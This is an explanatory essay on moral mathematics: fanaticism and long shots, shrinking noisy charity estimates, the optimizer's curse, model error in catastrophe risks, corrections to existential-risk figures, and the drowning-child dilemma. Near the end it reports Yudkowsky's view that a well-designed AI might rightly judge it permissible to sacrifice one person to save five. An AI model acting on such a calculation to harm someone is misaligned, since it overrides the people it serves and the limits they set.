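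Risk weighting, which the philosopher Lara Buchak developed, changes the probabilities and leaves the value of each outcome alone. A chance p of an outcome with utility u scores r(p) × u, where r is any function that rises from 0 to 1. If r(p) = p², a 50 percent chance of saving 200 people counts as a 25 percent chance and scores 50 instead of 100. This can express a dislike of risk, but it still leads to fanaticism when the stakes are large enough. A one-in-a-trillion chance scores 10^-24 for each life at stake, so a plan with that chance of saving 10^28 people would score 10,000 and beat the certain rescue. Only a ceiling on utility, or a function that drops to zero at some small probability, can prevent this.

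Tarsney's proposal requires people to choose an option that stochastically dominates the others, without scoring the options, and leaves the choice open where none does. Neither the official's plan nor the certain rescue dominates the other, because the rescue is more likely to save at least one person and only the plan has any chance of saving 10^18. Either choice is therefore permissible. On its own this rule is far too weak, since it would also permit someone to save ten people for certain instead of taking a 99 percent chance of saving a million. But uncertainty about the rest of the world can restore many ordinary verdicts, much as the distant survivors made the gamble dominate in the earlier table.

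In *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney (2023) argues that nobody can consistently satisfy the intuition against fanaticism in full generality, and he favours a middle position that neither requires taking long shots nor forbids it. This position lets people refuse Pascal's mugger without implying that anyone who pays him makes a mistake. Someone who thinks it would be wrong to sacrifice 1,000 people for a long-shot plan will find it too permissive.

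### Infinite prizes and undefined totals

Accepting fanaticism also creates problems. Someone who would give up any finite good for a tiny chance of a large enough finite prize should also give it up for the same chance of an infinite one. Beckstead and Thomas imagine that our descendants could either build a utopia or keep looking for a way to create infinite value. If they accepted fanaticism, they would keep spending nearly everything on the search even as they became almost certain that it was hopeless.

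Multiplying may also fail to give any answer. Wilkinson (2026), in *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, considers people who hold that lives matter equally whenever they occur, that an outcome is better if the total value of its lives is higher, and that we should rank risky options by expected value. He asks what these claims imply if the future might contain a Pasadena game, a gamble in which someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. If that takes n tosses, the result is a gain of 2^n / n when n is odd and a loss of the same size when n is even. Since the probability of taking n tosses is 1 / 2^n, the expected value is

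1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …

We can make this series add up to any number by reordering its terms, so the game has no expected value. Neither does any option with even a tiny chance of leading to it. If every option has such a chance, none is better than any other.

Wilkinson concedes that we might know nobody will ever play a Pasadena game. But he argues that our evidence about the future plausibly supports a distribution that also has no defined expected value, one that several existing extensions of expected value theory cannot handle either. He proposes a stronger extension that can compare such options without any risk aversion. If it works, people who count lives equally and give every probability its full weight can keep their view, but they need a more powerful rule than multiplying values by probabilities and adding the results.

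### Uncertainty about the theory itself

Someone who rejects fanaticism may still act on it if she is unsure of her view. Suppose the official handles her uncertainty like the person in the example of the villain who will electrocute two people, by multiplying each moral theory's scores by her confidence in that theory and adding the results. She is 99 percent confident in a theory with a ceiling, which never puts two options more than 5,000 points apart. She gives the other 1 percent to linear valuation with full probabilities, at one point per life. The linear theory favours the one-in-a-trillion plan by 999,000 points, which comes to 9,990 after multiplying by 1 percent. The theory with a ceiling can contribute at most 4,950 points against the plan, so the plan gets the higher total.

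Beckstead and Thomas show that this does not depend on the particular figures. If a person's own preferences follow expected utility, and she prefers an option whenever some theory she takes seriously favours it and none opposes it, then her utility function must be a weighted sum of the theories' functions:

u = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + …

Expected utility can be applied to moral uncertainty by weighting each theory's utility by one's confidence in the theory and adding the results. If one theory's utility has no upper limit, then neither does the sum, however small that theory's weight, as long as it is positive. Some philosophers suggest that this may be a reason to reject the method. The philosopher Calvin Baker argues that its defenders have not found a convincing way to keep long shots from dominating. A person could instead follow only the theory she finds most likely, but she would then ignore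 even a theory in which she had 49 percent confidence.

### Is refusing the gamble another kind of scope neglect?

People may be reluctant to let 1,000 people die for a small chance of saving 10^18 because nobody can picture 10^18 people, so they respond to the number only as "a great many". Beckstead and Thomas suggest that people's poor grasp of huge payoffs might debunk the intuition against fanaticism. They add that anyone offered such a gamble in real life would suspect a trick, and that this suspicion may affect our reaction to the idealised case.

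Wilkinson adds that people handle small probabilities just as badly. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence when the chance of a false match was 1 in 100 as when it was 1 in a million. In another, many respondents thought an operation with a 1 percent risk of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk. Some people would pay nothing to insure against a 1 percent chance of catastrophic loss. If people treat 1 percent as zero, their dismissal of a one-in-a-trillion chance is weak evidence that such a chance deserves no weight.

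This evidence doesn't show which way to correct the intuition, though. Someone who rounds one in a trillion down to zero undervalues the plan, but someone who pictures it as one in a million overvalues the plan by a factor of a million. Wilkinson notes that people also overestimate some probabilities. Understanding the odds better might make the plan look worse to many people who now find it tempting.

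The other reply is that valuing lives equally doesn't commit anyone to being neutral about risk, as the rescue team example showed. The official may fully grasp how many 10^18 lives is and still refuse to sacrifice 1,000 people when the sacrifice will almost certainly achieve nothing. Scope insensitivity, which can make a billion lives and 10^18 seem little different, can't explain that refusal.

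Her position is harder to maintain against the argument from distant survivors, which assumes only that equal lives add up, that an option is better if it dominates another, and that lives she can't affect are irrelevant to her choice. If she accepts the first two assumptions and still refuses, she must let the number of people in distant galaxies affect her choice. This is a better reason to doubt her refusal than anything psychologists have found, but the third assumption fails in some infinite cases, and she might reasonably reject it rather than give up the 1,000 people.

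Her refusal of the plan also does not justify ignoring small risks in general. If a town has a one-in-a-hundred chance of a flood that would kill 5,000 people, the expected toll is still about 50 deaths under either the threshold or the ceiling in the table.

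## Errors in the numbers that are multiplied

The town's expected death toll from a flood depends on two estimates, the chance of the flood and the number of deaths it would cause. Multiplying bad estimates correctly still gives a bad answer. The errors don't always cancel out, and some push the answer in a predictable direction.

### Shrinking a rough estimate

Holden Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell, which researches charities and recommends a few to donors. In GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), he argued against ranking charities by rough calculations of the good they do per dollar. He compares a new restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars to an older one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most of us would trust the older restaurant's score more. BeerAdvocate, a website that ranks beers, allows for this by adding ten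 imaginary reviews to each beer at the site's average score, which was then 3.66. With that formula, the new restaurant would score 3.97 and the older one 4.70.

Statisticians call this adjustment shrinkage. It moves a noisy estimate towards a prior, meaning what one would have expected before seeing the estimate. If the prior and the error both follow a bell curve, the adjusted estimate is

(m/s² + x/e²) / (1/s² + 1/e²)

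Here m is the average of the prior and s its spread (the standard deviation), x is the new estimate, and e is the spread of its error. Suppose charities do 1 unit of good per dollar on average, with a spread of 1. A rough calculation credits a new charity with 1,000 units, but the error has a spread of 1,000, so the truth could easily be 0 or 2,000. The adjusted estimate is

(1 + 1,000/1,000,000) / (1 + 1/1,000,000) ≈ 1.001

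The calculation changed the donor's expectation by a tenth of a percent. If she had instead cut the figure by 99 percent to be safe, she would still have expected 10 units. Karnofsky warns against such improvised discounts, which look cautious but can be far too small.

He applies the same formula to Pascal's mugger. If the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, an estimate of X whose error also has a standard deviation of X shrinks to X / (X² + 1). A claim of 10 is then worth about 0.1, and a claim of 1,000 about 0.001. Larger promises are therefore worth less, which removes the need for a threshold below which probabilities count as zero.

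### Why people dispute the prior

Those results depend heavily on the bell curve. With an average of 1 and a spread of 1, the chance that a charity really does 1,000 units of good is less than 1 in 10^200,000. Before looking at any evidence, a donor with this prior has almost ruled out the possibility that some charities are hundreds of times better than others. Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give to effective charities, claimed at the time that treating certain parasitic infections was about 100 times as effective as typical health programmes in the developing world.

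Karnofsky notes that the formula also works on the logarithms of the values. Suppose the median charity does 1 unit of good per dollar and about two-thirds of charities do between 0.1 and 10. If the error in the estimate of 1,000 has the same spread, a factor of ten in either direction, the adjusted figure is halfway between 1 and 1,000 on the logarithmic scale, or about 32. The table compares the two methods for claims of different sizes.

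| Claimed value | Bell curve, error as large as the claim | Logarithmic scale, error of a factor of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 | 1.001 | 32 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.000001 | 1,000 |

The last column gives the median. The average, which an expected-value calculation needs, is nearly four times higher because the distribution is skewed. On the logarithmic scale, a bigger claim counts for more, which is the reverse of Karnofsky's result about the mugger. A rough estimate still counts for less, though. If the estimate of 1,000 could be wrong by a factor of a thousand, the median falls to 2.

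A prior can also have a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values are rare but not vanishingly so. Suppose one charity in 400 does more than 10 units of good, one in 40,000 more than 100, and one in 4 million more than 1,000, with an average of 1. An estimate of 1,000 with an error of 1,000 still shrinks almost to 1, because ordinary charities are far more common and one of them could have produced this estimate. But if the error is only 100, the bell-curve prior gives 1.1 and the heavy-tailed prior gives about 970. Two donors who read the same good study could therefore disagree by a factor of nearly 900 only because they made different assumptions about charities in general.

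These assumptions are hard to check. Karnofsky asks whether the prior for a deworming charity should come from other deworming charities, from health charities, or from all charitable spending, and nobody has reliable averages for any of them. In the comments, a reader named David Barry took an estimate of $100 per life saved and assumed that it came from the best 5 percent of charities. A typical charity would then spend about $4,500 per life if the middle 95 percent of charities differed in cost by a factor of 10,000, and about $260 if they differed by a factor of ten. Barry later noticed that he had forgotten to adjust the $100 estimate itself. The philosopher Toby Ord, who helped found Giving What We Can, replied that even a logarithmic bell curve was wrong for the mugger, and only roughly right for health programmes, because some of them do harm and others save more money than they cost.

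Companies that run many online experiments are better placed to make this adjustment, because they can learn from past results how large effects usually are. Mudd (2026) reports in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* that such a method reduced bias in tests at Meta, even when its assumptions were substantially wrong. Charities have no comparable record, but skipping the adjustment is still unsafe, because taking the estimate of 1,000 at face value also assumes a prior, in which enormous values are as likely as ordinary ones.

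### The option that looks best

Even if each estimate is unbiased, the highest of several is probably too high. Smith and Winkler (2006) called this effect the optimizer's curse. Suppose a foundation compares ten projects that would each save 10 lives. Its staff's estimates are right on average, but their errors have a standard deviation of 3 lives. On average, the highest of the ten estimates will be about 14.6 lives, which is 1.54 standard deviations above the truth. If the foundation funds that project, it will save only 10 lives, although nobody exaggerated.

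Ben-Haim (2019) gives a short proof in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* that this holds in general. The chosen project has at least as high an estimate as the project that is really best, and its true value is no higher. So the staff have overestimated the chosen project by at least as much as they overestimated the best one. The error for the best one averages zero, so the error for the chosen one averages zero or more.

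Disappointment alone might not matter much. When the staff know equally little about every project, shrinking all the estimates by the same proportion leaves them in the same order, so the foundation still makes the best choice it can with what it knows. The harm comes when some estimates are rougher than others. Suppose nine speculative projects would each save 10 lives and a tenth, thoroughly studied, is known to save 12. If the errors in the nine estimates have a standard deviation of 3 lives, at least one of those projects will look better than the tenth about 93 percent of the time, and a foundation that follows its estimates will usually save 10 lives instead of 12.

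The remedy is to shrink each estimate toward a prior, shrinking less certain estimates more, and then choose the highest. Smith and Winkler proved that this removes the expected disappointment if the prior is right. Ben-Haim asks where the prior should come from, a problem GiveWell's readers also ran into.

The optimizer's curse is weaker when the estimates share the same errors. Smith and Winkler describe two equally good options whose estimates are each equally likely to be too high or too low. At least one estimate is too high 75 percent of the time if the errors are independent, but only 50 percent of the time if they always match. For example, several projects for preventing human extinction might all use the same guess about how many people will ever live. An error in that guess wouldn't distort a comparison among them, but it would distort a comparison with a malaria charity.

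Real differences between the options also weaken the curse, though less than Smith and Winkler first thought. For three options whose true values are one spread apart, they originally estimated the expected disappointment at 0.22 spreads. After a reader questioned the figures, Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected a mistake in their simulation, which raised the estimate to 0.54 spreads.

### When the argument itself is wrong

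Shrinkage deals with noise around an estimate. Model error, the possibility that the reasoning behind the estimate is itself wrong, needs a separate calculation. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, start from a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That is the chance of catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. Writing X for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound, the overall chance is

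P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe would have a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening if it were. Then

P(X) = 10^-9 × 0.999 + 10^-3 × 10^-3 ≈ 10^-6

The risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

A flaw rate of one in a thousand may be optimistic. One study estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the top ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. The physicists who planned the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 overlooked a reaction involving lithium-7. They expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

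Ord and colleagues also examine the safety case for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York State. One influential analysis concluded, after about 30 steps of reasoning, that the collider had less than a two-in-a-billion chance per year of producing a kind of matter that would consume the planet. If each step had a 1-in-10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have a 0.3 percent chance of containing one. The argument did contain a flaw. It relied on the fact that the Moon and stars had survived similar natural collisions, but if such disasters did happen, only people on planets that had escaped them would be left to reason about the risk. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out after the collider had been running for five years. After allowing for it, they still put the risk below one in a trillion per year.

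Allowing for model error raises very low probability estimates and lowers very high ones. Suppose an argument puts the chance of a disaster at 90 percent, but the argument has a 20 percent chance of being flawed, and without it we would put the risk at 5 percent. The combined probability is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.73. A middling estimate changes little if the argument is probably sound. The same applies to the probability of a benefit, so doubt about the model reduces the expected value of a project that is supposed to be almost certain to work.

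Much depends on P(X | not A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails, and Ord and colleagues admit that for a particle collider we have very little idea what it is. A legal paper, *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), puts the chance that the safety assessment for the Large Hadron Collider is in error at roughly one in 10 or one in 100, and uses this as the main part of an upper bound on the risk. The bound is very loose, since most mistakes in a safety report would not mean that the planet is in danger. *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* gives a case in which model error makes no difference. We may be wrong about how a lottery picks its winner, but if we have no more reason to think it is fixed in favour of Bob than of anyone else, our estimate of his chance stays the same.

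Ord and colleagues apply their formula to their own paper. If there is a 90 percent chance that their method is mistaken and the one-in-a-billion figure should stand, the overall risk is still about one in 10 million. In the comments on his post, Karnofsky objected that this resembles the reasoning he was attacking, in which people concede that an extravagant claim is 99.99 percent likely to be false and then base their decision on the remaining 0.01 percent. Ord answered that the paper's method is consistent with using a prior, though not one shaped like a bell curve. Their underlying disagreement was about P(X | not A), which is itself a prior. For someone who thinks a collider is about as likely to destroy the world as a dropped pencil, the formula adds almost nothing to the estimated risk.

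### Thorstad's corrections

Estimates of the value of preventing human extinction can be wrong simply because people leave things out. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) recalculates several of these estimates, assuming for the sake of argument that the best outcome is the one with the most total well-being.

Thorstad begins with Bostrom's claim that cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. Bostrom assumed that a billion people could live on Earth at any time for a billion years, which makes 10^16 lives, and multiplied by 10^-8. Thorstad replies that this treats the risk over the whole billion years as a single risk. For humanity to have even a 10^-8 chance of lasting that long, the risk of extinction has to stay below about two in a million in every century. Many people who make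 such calculations put this century's risk at 15 to 20 percent. Bostrom's reduction therefore requires making the world about 100,000 times safer and keeping it that way for ten million centuries, which no living person can arrange. If the risk stayed at 20 percent per century, the expected number of future lives would be about 4 billion.

Thorstad next criticizes a 2017 estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie of the cost of reducing the risk of extinction from biological weapons and accidents. They supposed that spending $250 billion would cut this risk by 1 percent and that 10^16 years of human life were at stake. Their estimate ignored every other cause of extinction, although people saved from a pandemic may soon die in some other catastrophe. It also assumed that spending now would reduce the risk in all future centuries. The table shows the cost per year of life under one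 of their three models.

| Assumptions | Total risk of 1% per century | Total risk of 20% per century |
|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | $18 to $50 | $18 to $50 |
| Other causes of extinction included | $18 to $50 | $7,100 to $20,000 |
| Also, spending reduces only this century's risk | $1,800 to $5,000 | $35,000 to $100,000 |

Governments often pay tens of thousands of dollars for a year of life, so many of the corrected figures still look acceptable by that standard. Few beat the best global health charities, which Thorstad puts at about $100. Under the most optimistic of the three models, the fully corrected cost is at most $50 when the total risk is 1 percent, and between $250 and $1,000 when it is 20 percent. (Thorstad prints one of that model's original figures as $5.00, where the formula gives $0.50. The slip doesn't affect the corrected costs.)

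The table implies that there is less future to save if the danger of extinction stays high in every century. Yet people who want to convince others that preventing extinction is important often argue that the danger is very high.

The largest correction is to the future population. William MacAskill, one of the founders of effective altruism, has imagined 5 × 10^16 future lives, assuming that 10 billion people live on Earth for another 500 million years. But birth rates are falling almost everywhere. Michael Geruso and Dean Spears calculate that if they settle at 1.66 births per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, less than a millionth of MacAskill's figure. Thorstad also revises a model by Christian Tarsney in which humanity settles other stars, expanding at a tenth of the speed of light. If each new colony instead takes a thousand years to grow before it sends out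 settlers, expansion is twenty times slower. Spending on preventing extinction then beats spending on global health only if the risk stays below about 0.145 percent per century, compared with 1.34 percent in Tarsney's original model.

The main reply to the first two corrections is what Thorstad calls the Time of Perils hypothesis. Ord and others think that the risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if we survive the next few centuries. Thorstad doubts this, but a defender doesn't have to be confident of it. At a constant 20 percent risk per century, humanity can expect to last about 4 more centuries. A defender who gives that forecast a 99 percent chance, and gives a 1 percent chance to one in which the risk drops to one in 10,000 per century, should expect about 104. Averaging over models like this raises a low estimate, as the formula of Ord and colleagues does, and the result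 depends almost entirely on a forecast the defender thinks is probably wrong. A 1 percent chance is too large to raise the worries about fanaticism, but the defender needs a reason for choosing 1 percent rather than 0.01 percent.

Thorstad also considers replies to the population figures. Groups with high birth rates may make up a growing share of humanity, or technology may make children easier to raise. He answers that birth rates are falling in those groups as well, and that washing machines and disposable nappies didn't reverse the trend. His answer seems right for the next century or two, but it is much weaker for the next 10,000 years, because nobody has tested a demographic forecast over that long a period. Even a small chance that populations recover would greatly raise the expected number of lives. The corrections give good reason to distrust the astronomical figures, but they don't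 show that the true value is low.

### Effects that nobody can foresee

Because he found three omissions, Thorstad also infers that there are probably more. This connects his paper to what philosophers call cluelessness, our inability to know how our acts will affect the distant future. In his example, a driver might run over someone who would have founded a world government, or that person's main opponent, and the government might have been bad anyway.

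Some of this ignorance is harmless. We have no reason to think that driving down one street is more likely to kill the founder than driving down another, so the possibilities cancel out. Ord and colleagues say the same about dropping the pencil, which seems no more likely to destroy the world than holding on to it. The philosopher Hilary Greaves contrasts such cases with ones where we have reasons to expect large effects in both directions but no good way to weigh them. For example, saving children from malaria may change the size of a country's population, which may affect its economy, politics and environment, and these effects do not obviously cancel out.

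Suppose a gift certainly saves 10 lives now, and its long-run effects will either save another 1,000 or cause 1,000 deaths. If the evidence supports any probability between 40 and 60 percent for the good outcome, the expected value of the long-run effects is between −200 and +200 lives, and that of the whole gift is between −190 and +210. A donor who chooses 50 percent gets an expected value of 10 lives, but the evidence doesn't favour 50 percent over 45, which gives −90. If she instead calls one option better only when it has the higher expected value at every reasonable probability, she can't say that giving is better than not giving.

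Many people who care most about the distant future have hoped that preventing extinction escapes this problem. We can identify some of the dangers today, and if the future is likely to be good, preserving it is good whatever the details. Thorstad replies that estimates of how much good this does have left out at least three important factors. Still, the omissions he found affect how valuable the work is more than whether it is valuable at all, so a donor who thinks the future will be good can know that preventing extinction does good and remain very unsure how much.

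### Several weak arguments or one long chain

Karnofsky's response to unreliable numbers is to give more weight to conclusions that several unrelated lines of analysis support. An argument of ten steps, each 90 percent likely to be right, has a 35 percent chance of being right throughout. When independent arguments support the same conclusion, a flaw in one doesn't affect the others. Ord and colleagues praise a later safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider for using arguments of this kind. It argues that any black holes would evaporate, that any that didn't would be very unlikely to lose their electric charge, and that any that lasted and lost their charge would either take longer than the planet's natural lifetime to consume it or would already have destroyed stars we can see. If each argument had a 1-in-100 chance of being wrong, for unrelated reasons, the chance that all three were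 wrong would be one in a million.

Shrinkage leads to the same conclusion. On the logarithmic scale, one estimate of 1,000 that could be wrong by a factor of ten shrank to 32. Four independent estimates of 1,000, each equally rough, would shrink only to about 250. If all four used the same faulty survey, the result would still be 32.

Karnofsky calls this approach cluster thinking. GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* contrasts it with adjusting a probability for every doubt and then acting on the expected value alone. A cluster thinker is still more hesitant to act on a shaky 50 percent estimate than on a solid one. Karnofsky also prefers an openly stated intuition to a formula that is too rough. He thinks his intuitive prior reflects far more experience than he could write down, but he concedes that people can use their gut as an excuse to believe what they want.

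Commenters on the 2011 post pointed out that none of this is an objection to expected value. Ord thought Karnofsky had shown only that donors should calculate it properly. Dario Amodei, who had worked out the mathematics for the post, answered that this understated the point, because expected value can be the right goal even if explicit calculation is a poor way to pursue it. Another reader objected that charities may differ in value by many powers of ten, and that people often miss such differences when they judge without numbers.

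If a donor's sympathy, her friends' opinions and the popularity of a cause all depend on the picture of a single victim, they share one error and are not three independent arguments. Their agreement then gives her almost no information about whether a charity will help 2,000 people or 200,000. She needs at least one analysis based on the number of people helped.

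## Which intuitions a calculation may overrule

A donor who counts the people she could help will sometimes get an answer that conflicts with her intuitions. She may feel little for a distant crowd, think she owes more to the people near her, or refuse to harm one person to save several. Scope insensitivity is a good reason to correct her weak concern for the crowd, and when the costs and odds are equal, she can follow the count without giving up anything she values. The other two intuitions often arise in cases with only a few people, whom she can easily picture, so a calculation that overrules them needs some other justification.

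### Letting a child drown in order to give more

Richard Chappell's *Opposite Day* (2016) turns Singer's pond into a problem for people who calculate. Suppose the Against Malaria Foundation can save a life for about £2,000. You withdraw £4,000 to save two lives, and on the way to the post office you pass a young child drowning in a shallow pond. Nobody else is near, and jumping in will ruin the money. The arithmetic seems to go like this:

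1. A life matters equally whether it is near or far, seen or unseen.
2. If you jump in, you save one life. If you stay dry, you save two.
3. If you can save either one person or two others, and nothing else is at stake, you should save the two.
4. So you should let the child drown.

Almost everybody finds this horrifying. Mogensen (2019), in *The callousness objection*, points out that it seems to follow from reasoning very like that which Singer and his allies use to argue that we have demanding duties to give. This is awkward for them, because their argument starts from our certainty that we must save the child in the pond. They can reply that the original case shows only that a life matters more than wet clothes, which is still true here.

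The choice is between saving one person and saving two, so a failure to grasp large numbers can't explain the reaction. The reaction could still be insensitive to numbers if it stayed the same when the money would save 100 people, or 100,000. One of Chappell's readers imagined that saving the child would take three minutes, and that a 50-megaton bomb would destroy Berlin unless the rescuer spent those minutes reaching a switch. Chappell agreed that this is extreme enough to override the normal rule, so the duty to the child seems to give way at some number.

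Vividness is a more likely source of error. Chappell thinks most of us would leave the child if we could see ten others drowning in a second pond just beyond the first. He suggests we might react the same way to the malaria victims if we could see them as clearly. The reader wasn't convinced that a camera showing him the distant children would change his mind, but admitted he couldn't stop thinking that wet banknotes can be dried or replaced.

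Distance alone does not seem to be decisive either. *More Drowning Children*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, imagines a surgeon operating on a patient in China through a remote-controlled robot when a medical student on the Chinese side starts to choke. Being thousands of miles away is hardly an excuse for doing nothing. Chappell's reader also thought that someone could leave the child to flip a switch that would save two children from a bomb 1,000 kilometres away, and Chappell agreed. But Frances Kamm compared cases in which a visitor can pay $500 to set off a rescue machine beside her or in a distant part of the country, and argues that distance affects the duty even when both victims are equally salient.

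People who want to keep the child alive and still give generously have several answers:

- **Deny that the case is realistic.** You could take the money out of your pocket, replace it, or raise it again, and a donation never guarantees two lives. This removes most real conflicts but does not answer the question as posed. Chappell suggests imagining a fire imp that guards the pond and lets you through only if you give it £4,000 to burn.
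- **Limit what the intuition covers.** It favours people in danger in front of us, so it gives no support to a local charity over a foreign one when the people who need help are out of sight in both cases.
- **Separate two measures of a duty's strength.** We might have to give up as much to save a distant child as a near one, and still have to save the near one first when we can't do both. Kamm has argued that the sacrifice a duty demands and its priority in a conflict can come apart. Mogensen also tries to keep both intuitions, that the duty to donate is as strong as the duty in the original pond case and that one should not let the child drown to save more people.
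- **Accept the conclusion.** On this view, the horror comes from the child's visibility, which doesn't make her life worth more.

Accepting the conclusion may commit someone to more than buying malaria nets. According to an abstract on PhilPeople, Mogensen argues that utilitarianism seems to let obligations to benefit the far future override any obligation to help people who are badly off now. If so, the same arithmetic would favour spending the £4,000 on the far future instead of on the child or the nets.

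Duties to family are harder to explain by vividness. In another of the reader's cases, three young strangers are drowning in a pond 70 metres east of Alice, and her daughter is drowning in a pond 70 metres to the west. He thinks Alice should go to her daughter first, and Chappell agrees. Most people would expect her to do so even if she could see all four children equally well and knew that three is more than one.

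### The right act and the right way to choose

Chappell's post is written as a speech by his "evil twin", who says that anyone who let the child drown would be a moral robot, moved more by maths than by sympathy. This is a judgment about a person's character, and it might be correct even if the act saved more lives. Many philosophers distinguish a standard of rightness, which is what makes an act right, from a decision procedure, which is how a person chooses what to do. A doctor may think a treatment is right because it gives patients the best chance of recovery, and still follow a checklist instead of estimating each patient's chances.

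The philosopher R. M. Hare built a theory on this separation in his 1981 book *Moral Thinking*. At what he called the critical level, an "archangel" with perfect knowledge, unlimited time and no bias towards himself would work out which act has the best results. Human beings mostly have to think at the intuitive level, where they follow fairly simple principles that their upbringing has made second nature. Critical thinking is used to choose the principles that will do most good when ordinary people adopt them, and to settle conflicts between those principles.

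For the pond, the principle would presumably be to save a child drowning in front of you. People who stopped to compare the child with other uses of their money would rarely find a real conflict, and some would reach the wrong answer or arrive too late. Some who walked on to protect the £4,000 would never send it. But if we stipulate that none of this will happen, then under Hare's theory the archangel would let the child drown. The theory explains why we should be people who jump in, but it doesn't show that jumping in is right in the case as described.

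Bernard Williams objected that one person can't easily live at both levels. A woman who rescues a child out of love doesn't think of her love as a useful disposition, and if she starts to, it may stop motivating her. This is a serious objection to asking whether a principle applies while a child is drowning, but it has less force against reviewing one's principles occasionally, away from any emergency.

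### Prohibitions on harming

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, which gives advice on careers that do good, Mogensen describes Judith Thomson's transplant case. Five people are dying of organ failure, and a doctor could save them by killing a healthy young man and giving them his organs. We assume the killing would have no further bad effects. It still seems wrong, and Mogensen says intuitions like this are the strongest reason to reject consequentialism, the view that right acts are those that suitably promote the good. He favours the philosopher W. D. Ross's view that doing good is one of several sources of moral reasons, along with rights and promises.

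A person who holds this view can calculate which charity saves the most lives and still refuse to kill anyone for the sake of a larger total. As in the footbridge case, scope insensitivity gives her no reason to change her mind, though it might bear on how many lives would justify an exception. If she is as unwilling to lie to save a million people as to save one, she may be ignoring the number.

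Bartels (2008) challenges prohibitions more strongly. It found that when people judged two options together, the total harm influenced their approval, but whether the harm was done or allowed did not. This suggests that some people don't endorse the distinction once they compare cases, although the experiments with switches and trap doors mostly made people more reluctant to kill.

The other is Mogensen and MacAskill's Paralysis Argument. Even driving to a shop slightly alters who meets whom and which children are born. Over the centuries, the trip will therefore lead to many deaths that would not otherwise have happened, and prevent many others. If harms we cause count for more than equal benefits, the expected harms outweigh the expected benefits, and we should do as little as possible. Since nobody believes this, something must be wrong with the usual account of the prohibition on causing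 harm or with how the argument applies it. A defender could restrict the prohibition to harms that people intend or can foresee for particular victims. Mogensen and MacAskill suggest accepting, in practice, a very demanding duty to benefit people in the long run.

### Yudkowsky's restriction

Yudkowsky, who coined the slogan about multiplying, also tells people not to act on some of their calculations. In *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (October 2008), he writes that humans run on "corrupted hardware". Our ancestors may have evolved to believe sincerely that they should seize power for the good of the tribe, because those who seized it left more descendants. If so, your feeling that a coup you led would help everybody is weak evidence that it would. He recommends rules that sound paradoxical, such as not murdering for the good of the tribe even when murder would benefit the tribe.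 He avoids the wording "even when it seems to benefit the tribe" because people would answer that in their case it really does.

A simple calculation shows how such a rule can save lives. Suppose someone concludes that killing one person will save five. If he is right, the killing saves four lives on balance, and if he is wrong it costs one. With a probability p that he is right, the expected gain is

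4p − (1 − p) = 5p − 1

This is positive only if p is above 20 percent. If fewer than one in five people who reach such conclusions are right, a rule against acting on them saves more lives than letting everyone act on their own calculations. Jonathan Baron, the psychologist who studied insensitivity to quantity with Greene, makes a similar point in *Moral rules* (2011). He says a person who thinks an act of terrorism is for the greater good should consider how many past terrorists were just as sure of the same thing and were obviously wrong.

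In principle, the chance of self-deception belongs inside the calculation, like any other uncertainty. But someone committed to a self-serving plan will probably underestimate his own corruption, and a person who could estimate it accurately would not need the rule.

Yudkowsky, who calls his position reflective consequentialism, does not think the prohibitions are basic moral truths. He imagines a philosopher who stipulates that murdering one person is certain to save five, and someone who replies that no human can know this. Yudkowsky calls that reply a dodge. He would not require a society of AIs with well-calibrated estimates to follow the rule, and he would not be alarmed if a well-designed AI judged it right to sacrifice one person for five. He also imagines minds with the opposite bias, which exaggerate the harm they do to others when they help themselves. They would need a rule that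 the ends do not prohibit the means, or they would refuse to breathe for fear of using someone else's oxygen.

Yudkowsky's choice of torture over dust specks is therefore a ranking of outcomes, not permission to torture. This restriction on acting applies best to plans that give the planner power or money, where people have a motive to fool themselves, and less well to plans from which the planner gains nothing. For doubtful cases in between, *Shut Up and Multiply* advises doing the sum but trusting one's gut at first. That is sensible for a beginner, but experience improves judgment only if people find out how their choices turned out, and a donor to a distant programme rarely does.

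### Does calculating lead to worse choices?

Bennis, Medin and Bartels (2010), in *The Costs and Benefits of Calculation and Moral Rules*, question the common assumption that people who follow moral rules are making mistakes that a cost-benefit analysis would avoid. They argue that calculation reliably finds the best option only in the narrow range of cases where people can clearly foresee the consequences. In a runaway trolley experiment, the experimenter creates such a case by stipulating that the plan will certainly save the five people on the track, and treats as an error any answer that depends on something else, such as doubt that the plan would work. Moral rules may reflect costs and benefits that evolution, culture and experience have taken into account but that a person doing a quick calculation can't see.

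The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer goes further in *Moral Satisficing* (2010), borrowing a distinction from Savage, the statistician whose axiom Allais's gambles challenge. In a "small world", such as a lottery, we know every option, outcome and probability, and can work out which choice is best. In a large world we don't know all of these, and surprises happen. Shortcuts that ignore information, which he calls satisficing, can then beat an attempt to maximise. The foundation whose highest estimate usually pointed to the wrong project is an example, because it would have done better with a crude rule to fund the best-studied project.

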